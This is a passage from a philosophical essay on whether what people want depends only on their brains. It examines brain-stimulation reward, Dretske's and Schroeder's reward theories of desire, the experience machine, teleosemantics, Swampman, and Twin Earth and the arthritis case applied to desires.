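That might work for the first few pulses, but it stops working once she learns anything. Olds's rats got through the maze faster each day, so their brains must have stored something about where the current was. Drugs that act on the same circuits can leave even longer-lasting traces. Robinson and Berridge report that in vulnerable individuals, repeated doses of drugs such as cocaine make the dopamine system react more strongly, and that this sensitisation lasts for months or years after the last dose. Researchers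 have found the increased dopamine release even in slices of brain removed from the animal, so the surroundings can't explain the difference. This evidence is only suggestive about electrodes because it comes from drugs, but the maze times show directly that stimulation changes what an animal has learned.

The holist's use of the case faces a serious problem. Just after the first pulse, the woman's brain may be organised as it was before, but there is no good reason to think that she wants anything new. By the time she presses all day, her wants may well have changed, but so has her brain, and an internalist can explain the change in her wants by the change in her brain. Olds's rats learned to press within a minute or two, so the organisation of their brains cannot have stayed the same for long.

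None of this refutes holism, because the holist can look for a better example, such as two people whose brains learned the same things in the same way but from different events in the world. Theories that define desire in terms of reward suggest how to construct such a case.

### Dretske and Schroeder on desire and reward

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske argued that a desire makes an organism receptive to a particular reward. Getting water from a lever makes a thirsty rat more likely to press it again, but has no such effect on a rat that isn't thirsty. On Dretske's view, thirst is a desire for water because water is what thirst makes rewarding. This account also explains the rat's behaviour. Thirst now causes the rat to press the lever, rather than turn in circles, because pressing led to water in the past.

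This theory suggests that the woman with the button wants the stimulation, since she presses the button because the current rewarded her for doing so. But spending time with her children before the operation also rewarded her through activity in her reward circuits. If a desire is for whatever does the rewarding, perhaps she only ever wanted that activity, and the superintelligence was right about everyone. To avoid this conclusion, a follower of Dretske has to explain why the relevant reward is the event in the world and not the brain activity it causes.

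Dretske's theory supports holism if the event in the world determines what an animal wants. Suppose two rats learn to press a lever. One gets food. The other gets nothing to eat, but electrodes give its brain exactly the signals that the food gives the first rat's brain, including the taste and the feeling of a full stomach. Their brains could match at every moment, yet on this version of the theory one rat wants food and the other wants stimulation. This is a better case for holism than wireheading because the two rats' brains don't differ. But Olds did nothing close to this, since his current only excited the cells around the tip of a wire. An internalist can also deny that the rats want different things. Both may want food, which only one of them ever gets, or both may want whatever produces that taste.

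Timothy Schroeder also ties desire to reward, but his theory gives a different answer about the woman. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he argued that to want something is to represent it as a reward. A person does this when perceiving or thinking that the thing is the case contributes to a reward signal in the brain that drives a certain kind of learning. The person doesn't have to think the words "this is a reward". On this theory, the woman wants her children to be happy because seeing them happy contributes to her reward signal. Desires normally also cause pleasure and action, but Schroeder holds that neither makes them desires.

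An electrode produces the reward signal without her having to represent anything as being so. The pulse therefore doesn't fulfil a desire, and the fact that it rewards her doesn't show that she wants it. As long as the sight of her children would still contribute to the signal, she still wants them to be happy, however much she neglects them. She could come to want the stimulation too, but only if the thought that she was getting it began to contribute to the signal in its own right. On Schroeder's theory, then, the observer is wrong at least at first, and finding out whether that had changed would require examining her brain.

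His theory doesn't settle whether holism is true. The connection between a representation and the reward signal is inside the brain, but we still need to know what makes the representation about her children. If that depends on her surroundings, the content of her desire does too.

Both theories rely on the brain having a single kind of reward, and the evidence complicates this. Schroeder identified the reward signal with dopamine release, but Robinson and Berridge report that rats with almost no dopamine could still learn to dislike a sweet taste. At least some learning about what is good and bad seems to happen without dopamine.

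### Foreseeing a reward and not wanting it

Most people who hear about Olds's rats do not try to have an electrode implanted in their own brains. If people simply wanted reward, this would be puzzling, because they can see that an electrode might give them a lot of it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offers an explanation in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He thinks that the brain learns a model of the world during a person's life and that desires attach to parts of this model, such as the idea of candy or of a friend. A separate, much simpler process compares the reward the person expected with the reward that arrives. When the two differ, it adjusts how desirable the person finds the ideas they have in mind at that moment.

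Byrnes gives the example of a child who learns that eating candy brings a reward. The idea of candy becomes more attractive until she predicts the reward accurately. Years later she learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward. Since the reward no longer surprises her, the idea of those signals doesn't become attractive. She knows that the signals would be rewarding, but she wants the candy. Byrnes calls this "Finders Keepers" and relates it to blocking, an effect in which an animal that already expects a reward from one cue learns little about another.

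He accepts that people can want the reward itself. If someone is thinking about reward when an unexpected reward comes, the idea of reward may become more attractive. He distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, in which a person would like more reward if nothing else changed, from a strong one, in which she cares about nothing else. If we equate such a drive with wanting to feel good, he thinks nearly everyone has the weak one and almost nobody has the strong one.

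Byrnes's account also explains why the woman might refuse the electrode beforehand but press the button all day once she had it. The first pulses would be much more rewarding than she expected, so whatever she was thinking about, such as the button, would become more desirable. But on this account the operation changes her desires by changing her brain, as an internalist would expect. Byrnes treats desires as working parts of what the brain does, and does not say in detail what makes one part of the model about candy and another about friends. Holists and internalists could both accept his account and still disagree about that.

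### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone floating in its tank would think she was writing a great novel or making a friend, and would not know she was in the machine. Nozick expected people to refuse to enter it. He thought that they want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them, and that they want to be a certain kind of person and to be in contact with reality.

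In an essay on wireheading, Tomasik (2014) argues that people refuse to plug in because of what they care about beforehand. A machine that made a mother believe her family was perfectly happy would satisfy her desire to feel happy, but nobody would be looking after her children. Once inside, she would not mind, because she would believe all was well. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* uses a cruder machine that provides only intense pleasure, in a capsule that leaves Earth at nearly the speed of light, and reports that most people turn it down.

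Surveys suggest that people usually refuse to plug in, but that their answers depend heavily on how the question is put. When Dan Weijers gave students Nozick's scenario in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), 84 per cent said they would not plug in. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, in *Nozick's Experience Machine* (2018), found that 29 per cent would accept the machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them similarly pleasant experiences, and 89 per cent would take a pill that improved their functioning. Some people who refuse the machine may therefore dislike the tank and the wires more than the loss of contact with reality.

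Felipe De Brigard, in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), reversed the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole life in such a machine, and that they could either stay, with no memory of the conversation, or leave for their real life. When they were told nothing about that life, 46 per cent chose to stay. Half stayed when told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 87 per cent stayed when told that they were really in a maximum-security prison. If they cared only about contact with reality, far more should have left in all three cases. De Brigard's explanation is that people prefer the life they already have, whether or not it is real.

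But the surveys don't show that people want only pleasant experiences. A student who would stay in the machine to avoid prison may care about reality, but less than about staying out of prison. In the version with no information, more than half chose to leave a pleasant life for an unknown one. People may also be wrong about what they would do, and a commenter on *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* suspects that if the machine were easy to get, the streets would be empty. At most, the figures support the view that many people want some things outside their heads, and that these desires compete with others, including the desire for a familiar life.

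Internalists can accept all of that. Even if a woman refuses the machine because she wants real friends, her brain alone might determine that she wants real friends, as with the clue card in the treasure hunt. The surveys don't compare people with matching brains and different surroundings, so we can't learn from them whether the brain alone determines what someone wants.

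## The ancestral-environment case

In the LessWrong commenter's other example about people, the superintelligence meets them in their ancestral environment and concludes that they value nutritious food or healthy babies. Suppose it watches a woman climb a tree for ripe figs, eat some and take the rest to her daughter. The figs taste sweet and contain sugar. They give them both energy and keep them well nourished, and the woman leaves more descendants than a neighbour who doesn't care for figs. She may have wanted any of these results and got the others as side effects.

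As long as the results always occur together, the observer can't tell by watching her which one she wants. An observer who met her descendants today, with their diet drinks and contraceptives, would probably reach a different conclusion. As with the electrode, this helps the holist only if both observers are right, meaning that the woman in the tree wanted nutrition and a modern person with the same kind of brain wants sweetness.

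According to teleosemantic theories, the content of a mental state depends on what natural selection, or a similar process, favoured it for doing. These theories support holism because they imply that what people want depends on the past environment. But they don't support the commenter's example, since the ancestor and the modern person share that past.

### How selection gives a state a function

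A heart makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump blood, because hearts helped our ancestors survive by pumping. In David Papineau's *The Teleological Theory of Representation* (1993), the purpose of A is to do B if A exists now because some past process selected things that do B. No one needs to have intended the result, and a diseased heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping. Supporters of teleological theories hope to account for error in the same way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, since a state can have the function of matching the world and still fail to match it.

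Ruth Millikan, one of the first philosophers to develop such a theory, distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer. Papineau illustrates the distinction in *Teleosemantics* with monkeys that give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When one monkey gives the leopard call, the others run into the trees. The call's meaning depends on when this response is useful to the consumers. Running into the trees helps them only if there is a leopard, so the call means that there is one.

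Millikan applies the same idea to states inside a single animal. A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. The brain state that triggers this helped the frog's ancestors only when food was in front of them, so she thinks it represents frog food. Karen Neander disagrees because she looks at what produces the state, which is the frog's visual system. That system reacts to size, darkness and movement but can't detect nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to that. On her theory, the state represents something small, dark and moving. If the frog snaps at a drifting speck of dirt, it makes a mistake on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's.

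### From functions to desires

Papineau starts with desires, and takes a desire to be for "that effect which it is the desire's biological purpose to produce". Suppose some of our ancestors could form a certain type of desire. Together with their beliefs, it led them to act in ways that usually had a certain result. That result helped them survive and reproduce, so the ability to form the desire spread. Producing that result is now the desire's biological purpose, so the desire is for that result.

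The contents of beliefs follow from this. Suppose a man's desire for food combines with a belief to send him to the fridge. The belief is true if going there will get him food, so it is the belief that there is food in the fridge.

We can't settle what someone wants by leaving out evolution and defining truth and satisfaction in terms of each other, though that might seem simpler. On this definition, a belief is true when actions based on it satisfy the person's desires, and a desire is for whatever those actions achieve when the beliefs are true. Papineau compares this to solving one equation with two unknowns. We could say that the woman wants figs and believes there are figs in the tree, or that she wants pebbles and believes there are pebbles in the tree. If we make the same swap in all her beliefs and desires, true beliefs will still lead to satisfied desires. Her evolutionary history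 rules out pebbles, because pebbles did nothing to help the desire spread.

Thirst spread because it got people water, so the history also rules out the hiker's worn boots and her mistaken cup of gin as what she wants. Both examples were problems for the argument from functional role.

As Papineau says, this theory makes it unsurprising that desires do not supervene on the brain. A creature with the same brain and a different evolutionary past could want something else. But if an office worker today has inherited the same desire as the woman in the fig tree, they want the same thing, however different their present environments are. An observer who attributes different wants to them must be wrong about at least one, and an internalist would say the same if their brains matched.

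The worker and her ancestor could still want different things, for two reasons. First, some philosophers count only recent selection, because penguins' flippers don't have the function of flight even though penguins descend from birds whose forelimbs did. If many generations of selection in a new environment favoured a desire because of a different effect, what the desire was for could change too. Second, Papineau also counts learning as a kind of selection, as when a pigeon learns to press a bar for food. The worker and her ancestor learned different things, so on his theory their learned desires can differ, but then their brains probably differ as well.

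### What people want when they want something sweet

Papineau himself has used the desire for something sweet as an example. When the woman acts on it, she gets a sweet taste, sugar, calories, nutrition and, in the long run, more surviving offspring. In her environment these nearly always came together, but modern drinks separate them.

| Result | Ripe figs in the past | Sugary drink today | Diet drink today |
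|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet taste | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sugar | Yes | Yes | No |
| Calories | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
| Nutrition beyond calories | Yes | Little or none | Little or none |
| More surviving offspring | Slightly more likely | Doubtful | No |

A hospital patient on a glucose drip, conversely, gets sugar and calories without tasting anything. So if the office worker wants something sweet and drinks a diet cola, we have to know whether she wanted the taste, the sugar or the calories before we can say whether she got what she wanted.

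Millikan's approach seems to favour nutrition as the object of the worker's desire. A liking for sweet things helped our ancestors because sweet things fed them, just as snapping at specks helped frogs when the specks were food. On this view, the diet cola doesn't fulfil her desire, even if she finishes it and feels content.

Neander's theory is about perception, so it covers what the taste represents but not what the desire is for. The tongue reacts to sugar but not to its later effects on survival, so the taste presumably represents sugar. The sweetener would then make her taste something that isn't there. But the taste might instead represent whatever chemical feature makes both sugar and sweetener trigger the tongue's receptors, and then there would be no mistake.

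Papineau's definition fits all five results, because each was part of how the desire helped people to leave descendants. His own examples of what people want, such as warmth, sex and chocolate ice cream, are much more immediate results of action. This suggests that the worker wants a sweet taste or sweet food, but the definition alone does not rule out the later results.

### The indeterminacy objection

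PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content* describes this as the main objection to such theories. If functions are indeterminate, contents that depend on them will be too.

Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't distinguish between features that always occur together. If every small, dark, moving thing in a frog's pond was a fly, then snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things were equally useful. The usual reply is that selection depends on which feature caused the benefit. The heart's thumping always accompanied its pumping, but only the pumping helped animals survive. Similarly, eating ripe figs may always have made people's fingers sticky, but the stickiness didn't help them survive, so people didn't inherit a desire for it.

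That reply doesn't help with sweetness and calories, because both contributed. Neander raises the same problem with a gene in antelopes. Suppose the gene changes the shape of their haemoglobin, which lets them take up more oxygen. They can then live on higher ground, where they find richer summer pasture, become healthier and have more young. Selection favoured the gene for all these effects. We can't pick out one as the gene's function by separating the effects that helped from the side effects, because they all helped.

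Nicholas Agar responds by including all the relevant features in the content, so that the frog represents small, dark, moving food. By analogy, the worker would want sweet, nourishing food. Carolyn Price argues that every trait has a single correct function and offers rules for finding it. Dennett accepts, as he does for his coin machine, that there may be no fact about which description is right. Papineau accepts this for creatures without separate beliefs and desires, but he thinks people have both. Millikan and Neander each have a way of choosing among the effects, but they choose different ones.

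Paul Pietroski invented a species called the kimu to show what is wrong with choosing the beneficial effect. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation allowed some of them to see red. These kimu enjoy the sight, so every morning they climb the nearest hill, where they can see the sunrise or red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and that is the only reason the mutation spreads. Pietroski thinks it obvious that the kimu want to see red and may know nothing about snorf. On Millikan's theory, the new state in their brains represents a place free of snorf, and nothing in their brains represents red. Yet if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly run towards it.

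Millikan accepts this consequence. Price defends it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than watching the sunrise. But people do climb hills to watch the sunrise, and a desire to avoid snorf would not explain why the kimu run towards the flag.

We can learn more from the office worker than from the kimu, because we can tell her what is in the drink. If she wanted calories and wrongly believed the cola contained them, she should lose interest when she read the label. Many people read the label and drink it anyway, and some choose it because it has no calories. That is fairly good evidence that they want the sweet taste, and that wanting to stay slim affects how they get it. Papineau argues similarly that people don't simply aim to pass on their genes, because they go on eating chocolate after learning that it makes them fat and does nothing for their reproductive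 success.

This evidence makes "sweetness" the most convincing answer, but it is awkward for the historical view. We narrowed down the desire by asking what the worker would do if she learned more, and someone with the same brain but a different evolutionary history might do the same. A supporter of teleosemantics can reply that the worker's present dispositions only help choose among the effects that selection favoured, and that without selection the state would not be for anything. But then evolutionary history alone doesn't settle what she wants.

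New desires raise a related difficulty. Nobody in the ancestral environment wanted a sugar-free cola, so a desire for one can't have helped our ancestors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a desire to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing two carrots for horns. If a whole desire needs a history of selection to have content, the first person's desire to do this has no content. A better account gives the history to concepts, which people can combine into new desires, but then we need to know which concepts have their own history and how the others are built from them.

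### What evolution favoured and what people want

Offspring is the least plausible of the five candidates. Inclusive genetic fitness measures how well an organism spreads its genes, counting copies in relatives as well as its own descendants. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that no human had an explicit concept of it before the twentieth century. People have no instinctive revulsion towards condoms, and their brains don't check whether sex could lead to a baby before they enjoy it.

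Yudkowsky imagines creatures that care only about fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce, eat because they had worked out that reproduction required food, and stop eating sweets once sweets became harmful. He explains that evolution produced humans instead because brains learned from rewards long before any animal could reason about distant consequences. An animal could learn how to get more apples because they tasted good, though it could not foresee that sugary food in autumn would become fat, that the fat would get it through the winter, and that it would then mate in spring. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get things that already rewarded them. He describes the result as "a thousand shards of desire", including desires for sweet food, sex, status, music and the well-being of one's children.

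On this view, people carry out the adaptations they have inherited, whether or not these still spread their genes. Papineau, who defends teleosemantics, agrees with most of this, and his theory does not imply that people want whatever is good for their genes. He imagines "super-rational" beings that aim only to pass on their genes, and says that humans differ from them because tracking such a distant goal would have overtaxed our ancestors' minds.

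Papineau allows a belief's biological purpose to conflict with the believer's desires. In his example, Cuthbert Coward would rather escape unhurt than win a battle. Evolution may have made people like him prone to believe that they won't be hurt, because those who run away lose the spoils. If Cuthbert believes this, fights and is wounded, his false belief has served a biological purpose but frustrated his desire. Papineau therefore distinguishes the normal purpose of beliefs, which is to help people satisfy their desires, from special purposes like this one, and only the normal purpose determines what a belief is about.

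The observer's conclusion that "they value nutritious food" may well be a mistake about people who wanted food that tasted good and were nourished by it. "They value healthy babies" is more plausible. A parent who sits up all night with a sick child wants the child to recover, and many parents feel the same about adopted children. Contraception shows that people can want sex without wanting a baby from it, not that they don't care about the children they have. The observer would go wrong about babies only by concluding that people wanted as many descendants as possible.

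### Drives, preferences and the body's values

Papineau's theory requires desires to be real states in the brain, since natural selection can't favour something that doesn't exist. Kim Sterelny doubts that many of the desires we attribute to people are real brain states. Spurrett's *The Natural History of Desire* examines the argument of Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003).

Sterelny thinks there were good evolutionary reasons for animals to develop something like beliefs. A cockroach does well enough by running from any gust of air, but an animal that relies on a single cue is easy to fool, as when predators imitate the flashes of a firefly's mate. Reed warblers use several cues to tell their own eggs from a cuckoo's, including size, colour, shape, timing and whether they have recently seen a cuckoo near the nest. It also helps to be able to use the same information in different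 ways. An animal that has noticed a predator may flee, approach it or keep watch. Belief-like states can develop out of these abilities.

Sterelny doesn't think the same reasoning extends to desires. Selection doesn't favour deception between the parts of a body, so signals such as thirst can be simple and reliable. He asks what an animal would gain by acting on preferences about drinks when it could just act on the sensation of thirst. Ranking these drives in a fixed order could settle most conflicts. He accepts that humans also have preferences about the outside world, most clearly in games such as chess. But he denies that there is "even a rough mapping" between the preferences we attribute to people and the states that control their behaviour.

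If he is right, the woman in the fig tree may have had a craving that made her eat, without any inner state that represented sweetness, sugar or nutrition as a goal. Papineau's theory would then have nothing to assign content to.

Spurrett disagrees with Sterelny for three reasons. Signals inside the body are less clear than Sterelny supposes. Even if they were that clear, an animal would still have to work out how valuable different things around it were. Sterelny also expects too much of desires by concentrating on represented goals and planning how to reach them, when the value an animal attaches to what it perceives and to the actions open to it is simpler and comes first. Papineau adds that people can work out that a new shop around the corner might sell chocolate, which would be hard to explain if a craving simply triggered fixed behaviour. Sterelny could accept this about chocolate.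 His doubt is strongest for the simplest forms of hunger and thirst, which are also the desires that are easiest to explain by evolution.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, proposes that we treat the body's adaptations as implicit values that exist outside the brain. The body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and blood pressure within certain limits, and it has thousands of other adaptations that the brain does not consciously model. Miller worries that an AI designed to serve only the brain's preferences would ignore them. A self-driving car, for instance, should account for which injuries its passengers' bodies can't withstand, as well as the passengers' preference to live.

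Miller is right that an AI would need to know about these things to keep someone healthy, but a function is not a desire. A heart has the function of pumping blood but doesn't want to pump it. On Papineau's theory, a desire also has to combine with beliefs to guide action, which the control of blood sugar does not normally do. If the worker wants her blood sugar to stay at a healthy level, that is because she has learned something about diabetes. Even if the body had desires of its own, they would depend only on what is inside the skin, so most internalists could accept them.

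### What does Swampman want?

If a desire's content comes from its history, then a creature without a history has no desires. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the standard example in 1987. Particles in a swamp collide by accident and form a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson, which has no ancestors and no past.

Suppose that Davidson wants a slice of cake at that moment. Swampman's brain is in the same state, so he walks to the nearest café, asks for cake and eats it. On Papineau's theory, he doesn't want the cake, because nothing has ever selected his brain states for getting cake or anything else, and so they have no purpose. Even if Swampman took Davidson's place and had the same surroundings, only Davidson would have had desires. This is a much stronger form of holism than the commenter's, and many philosophers find it incredible. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* expresses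 their reaction in words borrowed from Shylock, asking whether Swampman does not have eyes, hands and passions, and whether he does not laugh when tickled.

Fred Dretske tried to weaken this reaction with a thought experiment about a car. A storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a replica of his old Toyota Tercel, identical except that the needle on its fuel gauge never moves. Dretske says that the gauge isn't failing to do anything, though we are inclined to call it broken, because nobody designed it to measure fuel. We may be making the same mistake about Swampman, because in real life anything that looks so well designed does have a history of design or selection. The comparison is less persuasive for desires. If someone locked Swampman in a room without food and he begged to be let out, it would be much harder to accept that he didn't want anything than it is to accept that the needle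 has no job.

Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about imaginary creatures are the wrong test. Their theory is about what desires really are, as chemistry is about what water really is. A liquid could look and taste like water without being water, and people who knew no chemistry would be fooled. Likewise, Swampman could seem to have desires without having them. On this view, we should choose the theory that best explains the desires of actual people and animals, and accept what it implies about Swampman.

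That is a reasonable way to judge a theory, but it strengthens the indeterminacy objection. Teleosemantic theories disagree about the office worker and her diet cola, and the most convincing answer depends partly on how she would behave now.

Consciousness makes the problem harder. Many philosophers think that what someone experiences depends only on the physical state of their body at the time. If so, the cake tastes sweet to Swampman, and it presumably seems to him that he is eating something sweet. But if something seems a certain way to him, he has a mental state with content. Dretske avoids this by denying that Swampman is conscious. A supporter who finds that too extreme can say that things seem some way to Swampman, but that these seemings can't be true or false in the usual sense.

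Under Papineau's broad notion of selection, Swampman lacks desires only temporarily. If learning can give a state its purpose, he should begin to acquire desires as soon as experience shapes what he does. After a few successful visits to the café, he might want cake because getting it had strengthened the state that sends him there. The theory would still imply that he wanted nothing on his first visit, even though he asked for cake in the same words Davidson would have used.

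## Twin Earth and the arthritis case, applied to desires

Swampman is hard to take seriously partly because he has no past. In two older thought experiments, both people have ordinary lives and differ only in the liquid around them (Twin Earth) or in how their neighbours use a word (the arthritis case). Philosophers have mostly discussed what these cases imply about beliefs. Woodling (2016), in *Externalist Thought Experiments and Directions of Fit*, argued that they favour internalism when applied to desires.

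### Oscar's water and the patient's arthritis

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is almost exactly like Earth. The liquid in its rivers tastes like water and quenches thirst, and people there call it "water", but it has a long chemical formula that Putnam shortened to XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam supposed that Oscar, an ordinary English speaker on Earth in 1750, had a double on Twin Earth with exactly the same thoughts and feelings. He argued that Oscar's word "water" still applied only to H2O, and his double's only to XYZ. The two men's psychological states matched, so those states could not determine what their words applied to.

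Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, described a patient who has had arthritis in his wrists, fingers and ankles for years and tells his doctor that he fears it has spread to his thigh. The doctor says that it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge then imagined that the same man had grown up with the same body and pains, and had heard the same words, but in a community where doctors and dictionaries also use "arthritis" for ailments like the one in his thigh. Philosophers call this broader disease "tharthritis". Nobody in that community could have taught him the idea of arthritis, so Burge concluded that he would have no beliefs or fears about arthritis. His statement to the doctor would be about tharthritis, and it would be true. Until he made that statement, everything inside him would be the same in both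 communities.

### Why Oscar's word applies only to H2O

Oscar knew nothing that would distinguish H2O from XYZ, so something other than his own knowledge must limit his word to H2O. Suppose he points to a glass and says that the liquid in it is called "water". According to Putnam, he assumes that this is the same liquid as most of what he and other speakers call "water", and the word applies to whatever is the same liquid as that. Scientists may need a long time to find out which samples are the same liquid, but people can use the word in the meantime. Putnam said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and had the same idea of both, yet he was still talking about elms when he said "elm".

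Ball (2007), in *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession*, explains Saul Kripke's similar theory, which philosophers call a causal theory of reference. On this theory, someone first names gold by pointing to samples or describing them. Other people learn the word from that speaker and pass it on. A later speaker's word refers to gold because a chain of speakers connects it to the first naming, even if she knows very little about gold.

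If someone points to a duck and names it, the pointing alone doesn't settle whether the name is for ducks, for birds or for that one duck. *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?* (Farkas 2003) describes a common answer, that what the name covers also depends on what the speaker would go on to apply it to. But if that were all that mattered, Oscar's word "water" would cover XYZ too, since he would have called XYZ "water". Putnam's result therefore requires the word's actual history to count as well.

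Ball points out, however, that the first speaker can use a description to name a substance that neither she nor anyone she knows has ever encountered. Chemists on a planet without water might work out that hydrogen and oxygen could combine, and so think about H2O. This matters for desires because people often want things that do not exist yet. On Ball's view, the environment helps determine what Oscar's thoughts are about, but no simple rule requires him to have encountered a thing before he can want it.

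### From words to thoughts

An internalist about desires can accept Putnam's conclusion so far, because it was about words, and Putnam even said that the two men's thoughts were the same. For the step from words to beliefs, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1977 paper by Colin McGinn. When Oscar sincerely says that water quenches thirst, he expresses a belief that is true only if H2O quenches thirst, while his double's belief is true only if XYZ does. If beliefs that are true under different conditions are different beliefs, the two men believe different things.

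Burge agreed with McGinn that Putnam should have gone further, but in *Other Bodies* (1982) he objected that McGinn had shown only that the two men's beliefs are about different liquids. That would make the case like the hiker's desire to drink from her sister's flask, which internalists can accept. Burge wanted to show that the contents themselves differ. In his version, Adam hopes there is some water within twenty miles, while his double on Twin Earth hopes there is some "twater", Burge's word for XYZ. Burge gave two reasons for denying that the double's hope is about water. The double has never had contact with water or with anyone who has, so it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. And if his thoughts were about water, many of his everyday beliefs would be false, although they serve him just as well as Adam's serve Adam. Human bodies contain a lot of water, so the two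 men couldn't match exactly, but Burge pointed out that the same argument works with aluminium.

Woodling complains that the classic cases are about beliefs, but he doesn't mention that Burge's examples also included a hope and a fear. However, Burge didn't ask what would fulfil Adam's hope, and his second reason depends on whether beliefs are true.

Both reasons are open to question. In *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, Dierig (2025) argues that Burge needed a theory of how people acquire concepts and didn't provide one. He adds that Oscar gets on well because there is a drinkable liquid nearby, and would do so even if that liquid were XYZ. Dierig thinks there is a better argument for externalism about beliefs, but it requires four assumptions: that XYZ is not water, that the causal theory is right about the word "water", that a correct translation never turns a true sentence into a false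 one, and that anyone who sincerely agrees with a sentence after thinking about it believes what the sentence says.

To apply Dierig's argument to desires, we would need to assume that anyone who sincerely says "I want some water" wants what those words mean. Woodling denies this. He accepts that "water" may mean different things on the two planets, but he thinks people can misdescribe their own desires.

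### The bottle from Earth

Woodling imagines being moved to Twin Earth without knowing it, along with a bottle of water he filled at home. According to PhilPapers' *Externalism and Slow Switching*, externalists often hold that a person's word "water" would still mean H2O just after such a move but would gradually come to mean XYZ. Suppose that, after enough time has passed, he says he wants a drink of water and drinks from the bottle. If he now wants XYZ, he hasn't got what he wanted, and to get it he would have to drink something else that seems exactly the same. Woodling thinks it is obvious that the bottle fulfilled his desire.

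To compare two people with identical brains, which the story doesn't do, we can imagine giving a glass of H2O to Oscar's double, who has never left Twin Earth. If H2O would satisfy the double's desire as well as XYZ would, and the same is true of Oscar's desire, then the same things satisfy both men's desires. If satisfaction conditions fix content, as is usually assumed, the two men want the same thing, as internalists say.

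Externalists disagree about what happens to the traveller's original concept of water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* distinguishes the view that a new concept replaces it from the view that he keeps it and gains a second. Woodling argues that both views cause trouble for anyone who bases externalism on Twin Earth. If the old concept has gone, the traveller can want only XYZ, and the externalist has to say that the bottle didn't fulfil his desire. If he has both concepts, the externalist can say that he was using the old one and did get what he wanted. But then what someone wants depends on which concept he is using at the time, and Woodling objects that Putnam's story doesn't give enough detail about Oscar to settle that.

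His argument against the second view is weaker. At one point he treats it as the view that the traveller has a single concept covering both liquids, and he is right that Oscar and his double would have the same thoughts if they shared such a concept. But someone who keeps an old concept and adds a new one has two concepts, one for each liquid. Oscar has never moved and has met only H2O and people who talk about H2O, so he has no second concept to choose. Woodling has a better objection that doesn't depend on anyone moving, which is that when Oscar is thirsty, he may just be thinking of a clear, tasteless, drinkable liquid.

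### Wanting the arthritis in one's thigh to go away

In Woodling's version of the arthritis case, Burge's patient says "I want the arthritis in my thigh to go away", and so does his double, whose community uses "arthritis" more broadly. Then the pain stops for both of them. According to Woodling, an externalist has to say that only the double got what he wanted. The patient wanted relief from arthritis in his thigh, and since there can be no such thing, nothing could fulfil his desire.

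Woodling accepts that people sometimes want impossible things, as when a child wants Santa to bring her a pony. But the patient's desire is about a real pain, which can stop or continue. If he later learned what "arthritis" means, he would admit that he had used the wrong word but still say that he got what he wanted. Woodling concludes that both men wanted the same thing, namely for the pain that felt to them like arthritis to stop.

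This is less damaging to externalism than it looks, because the same thing happens whenever a desire is based on a mistake. Suppose a man hears a noise in his cellar and wants the burglar to leave. The noise is actually coming from a cat, and when the cat leaves, he is relieved. We wouldn't conclude that by "burglar" he meant whatever was making the noise. Similarly, the patient's relief doesn't show that his desire was about something other than arthritis.

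Woodling's description of what the patient wants also contains the word "arthritis", which means something different in the double's community. An internalist would do better to say that both men want an end to the pain in the thigh that feels like the pain in their hands. Tim Crane, whose criticism of Burge is reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks instead that the patient has the idea of tharthritis in both communities but uses the wrong word for it in one of them. On that view, both men wanted the tharthritis in their thighs to go away, and it did. But Burge's patient gives up the view that he has arthritis in his thigh and asks what else might be wrong, rather than telling the doctor that he meant something else by "arthritis".

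### Could externalism be true only of beliefs?

Woodling concludes that Twin Earth and the arthritis case can't establish externalism without further arguments, but he doesn't claim to have refuted it. An externalist can agree and look for those arguments elsewhere. Jerry Fodor, for example, held that concepts have no internal structure and get their content from causal connections with things in the world. Woodling doesn't dispute Fodor's theory in this paper, because the theory doesn't rest on the classic cases.

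Woodling argues that externalists cannot save the classic cases by limiting them to beliefs, because people could then no longer act on their beliefs and desires together. Suppose the traveller wants some H2O and believes that XYZ will come out of the kitchen tap. This belief gives him no more reason to go to the kitchen than believing there is juice in the fridge gives someone who wants milk. Yet he does go to the kitchen for a drink. Similarly, the patient wants to be rid of what he calls "arthritis" and makes an appointment because he thinks the doctor can treat it. This explains the appointment only if his desire and his belief are about the same disease.

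Woodling is right about this, but externalists can use the point too. If beliefs and desires have to share their concepts, a good reason to think Oscar and his double have different beliefs is also a reason to think they have different desires. Woodling trusts his judgement about the bottle and concludes that the usual judgement about beliefs is mistaken. Someone more confident about the beliefs could instead conclude that we are wrong about the bottle.

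She might also object that the bottle story is too strange for intuitions about it to be reliable. Woodling answers that the original stories are just as strange, so she would have to give them up too.

### One desire or two?

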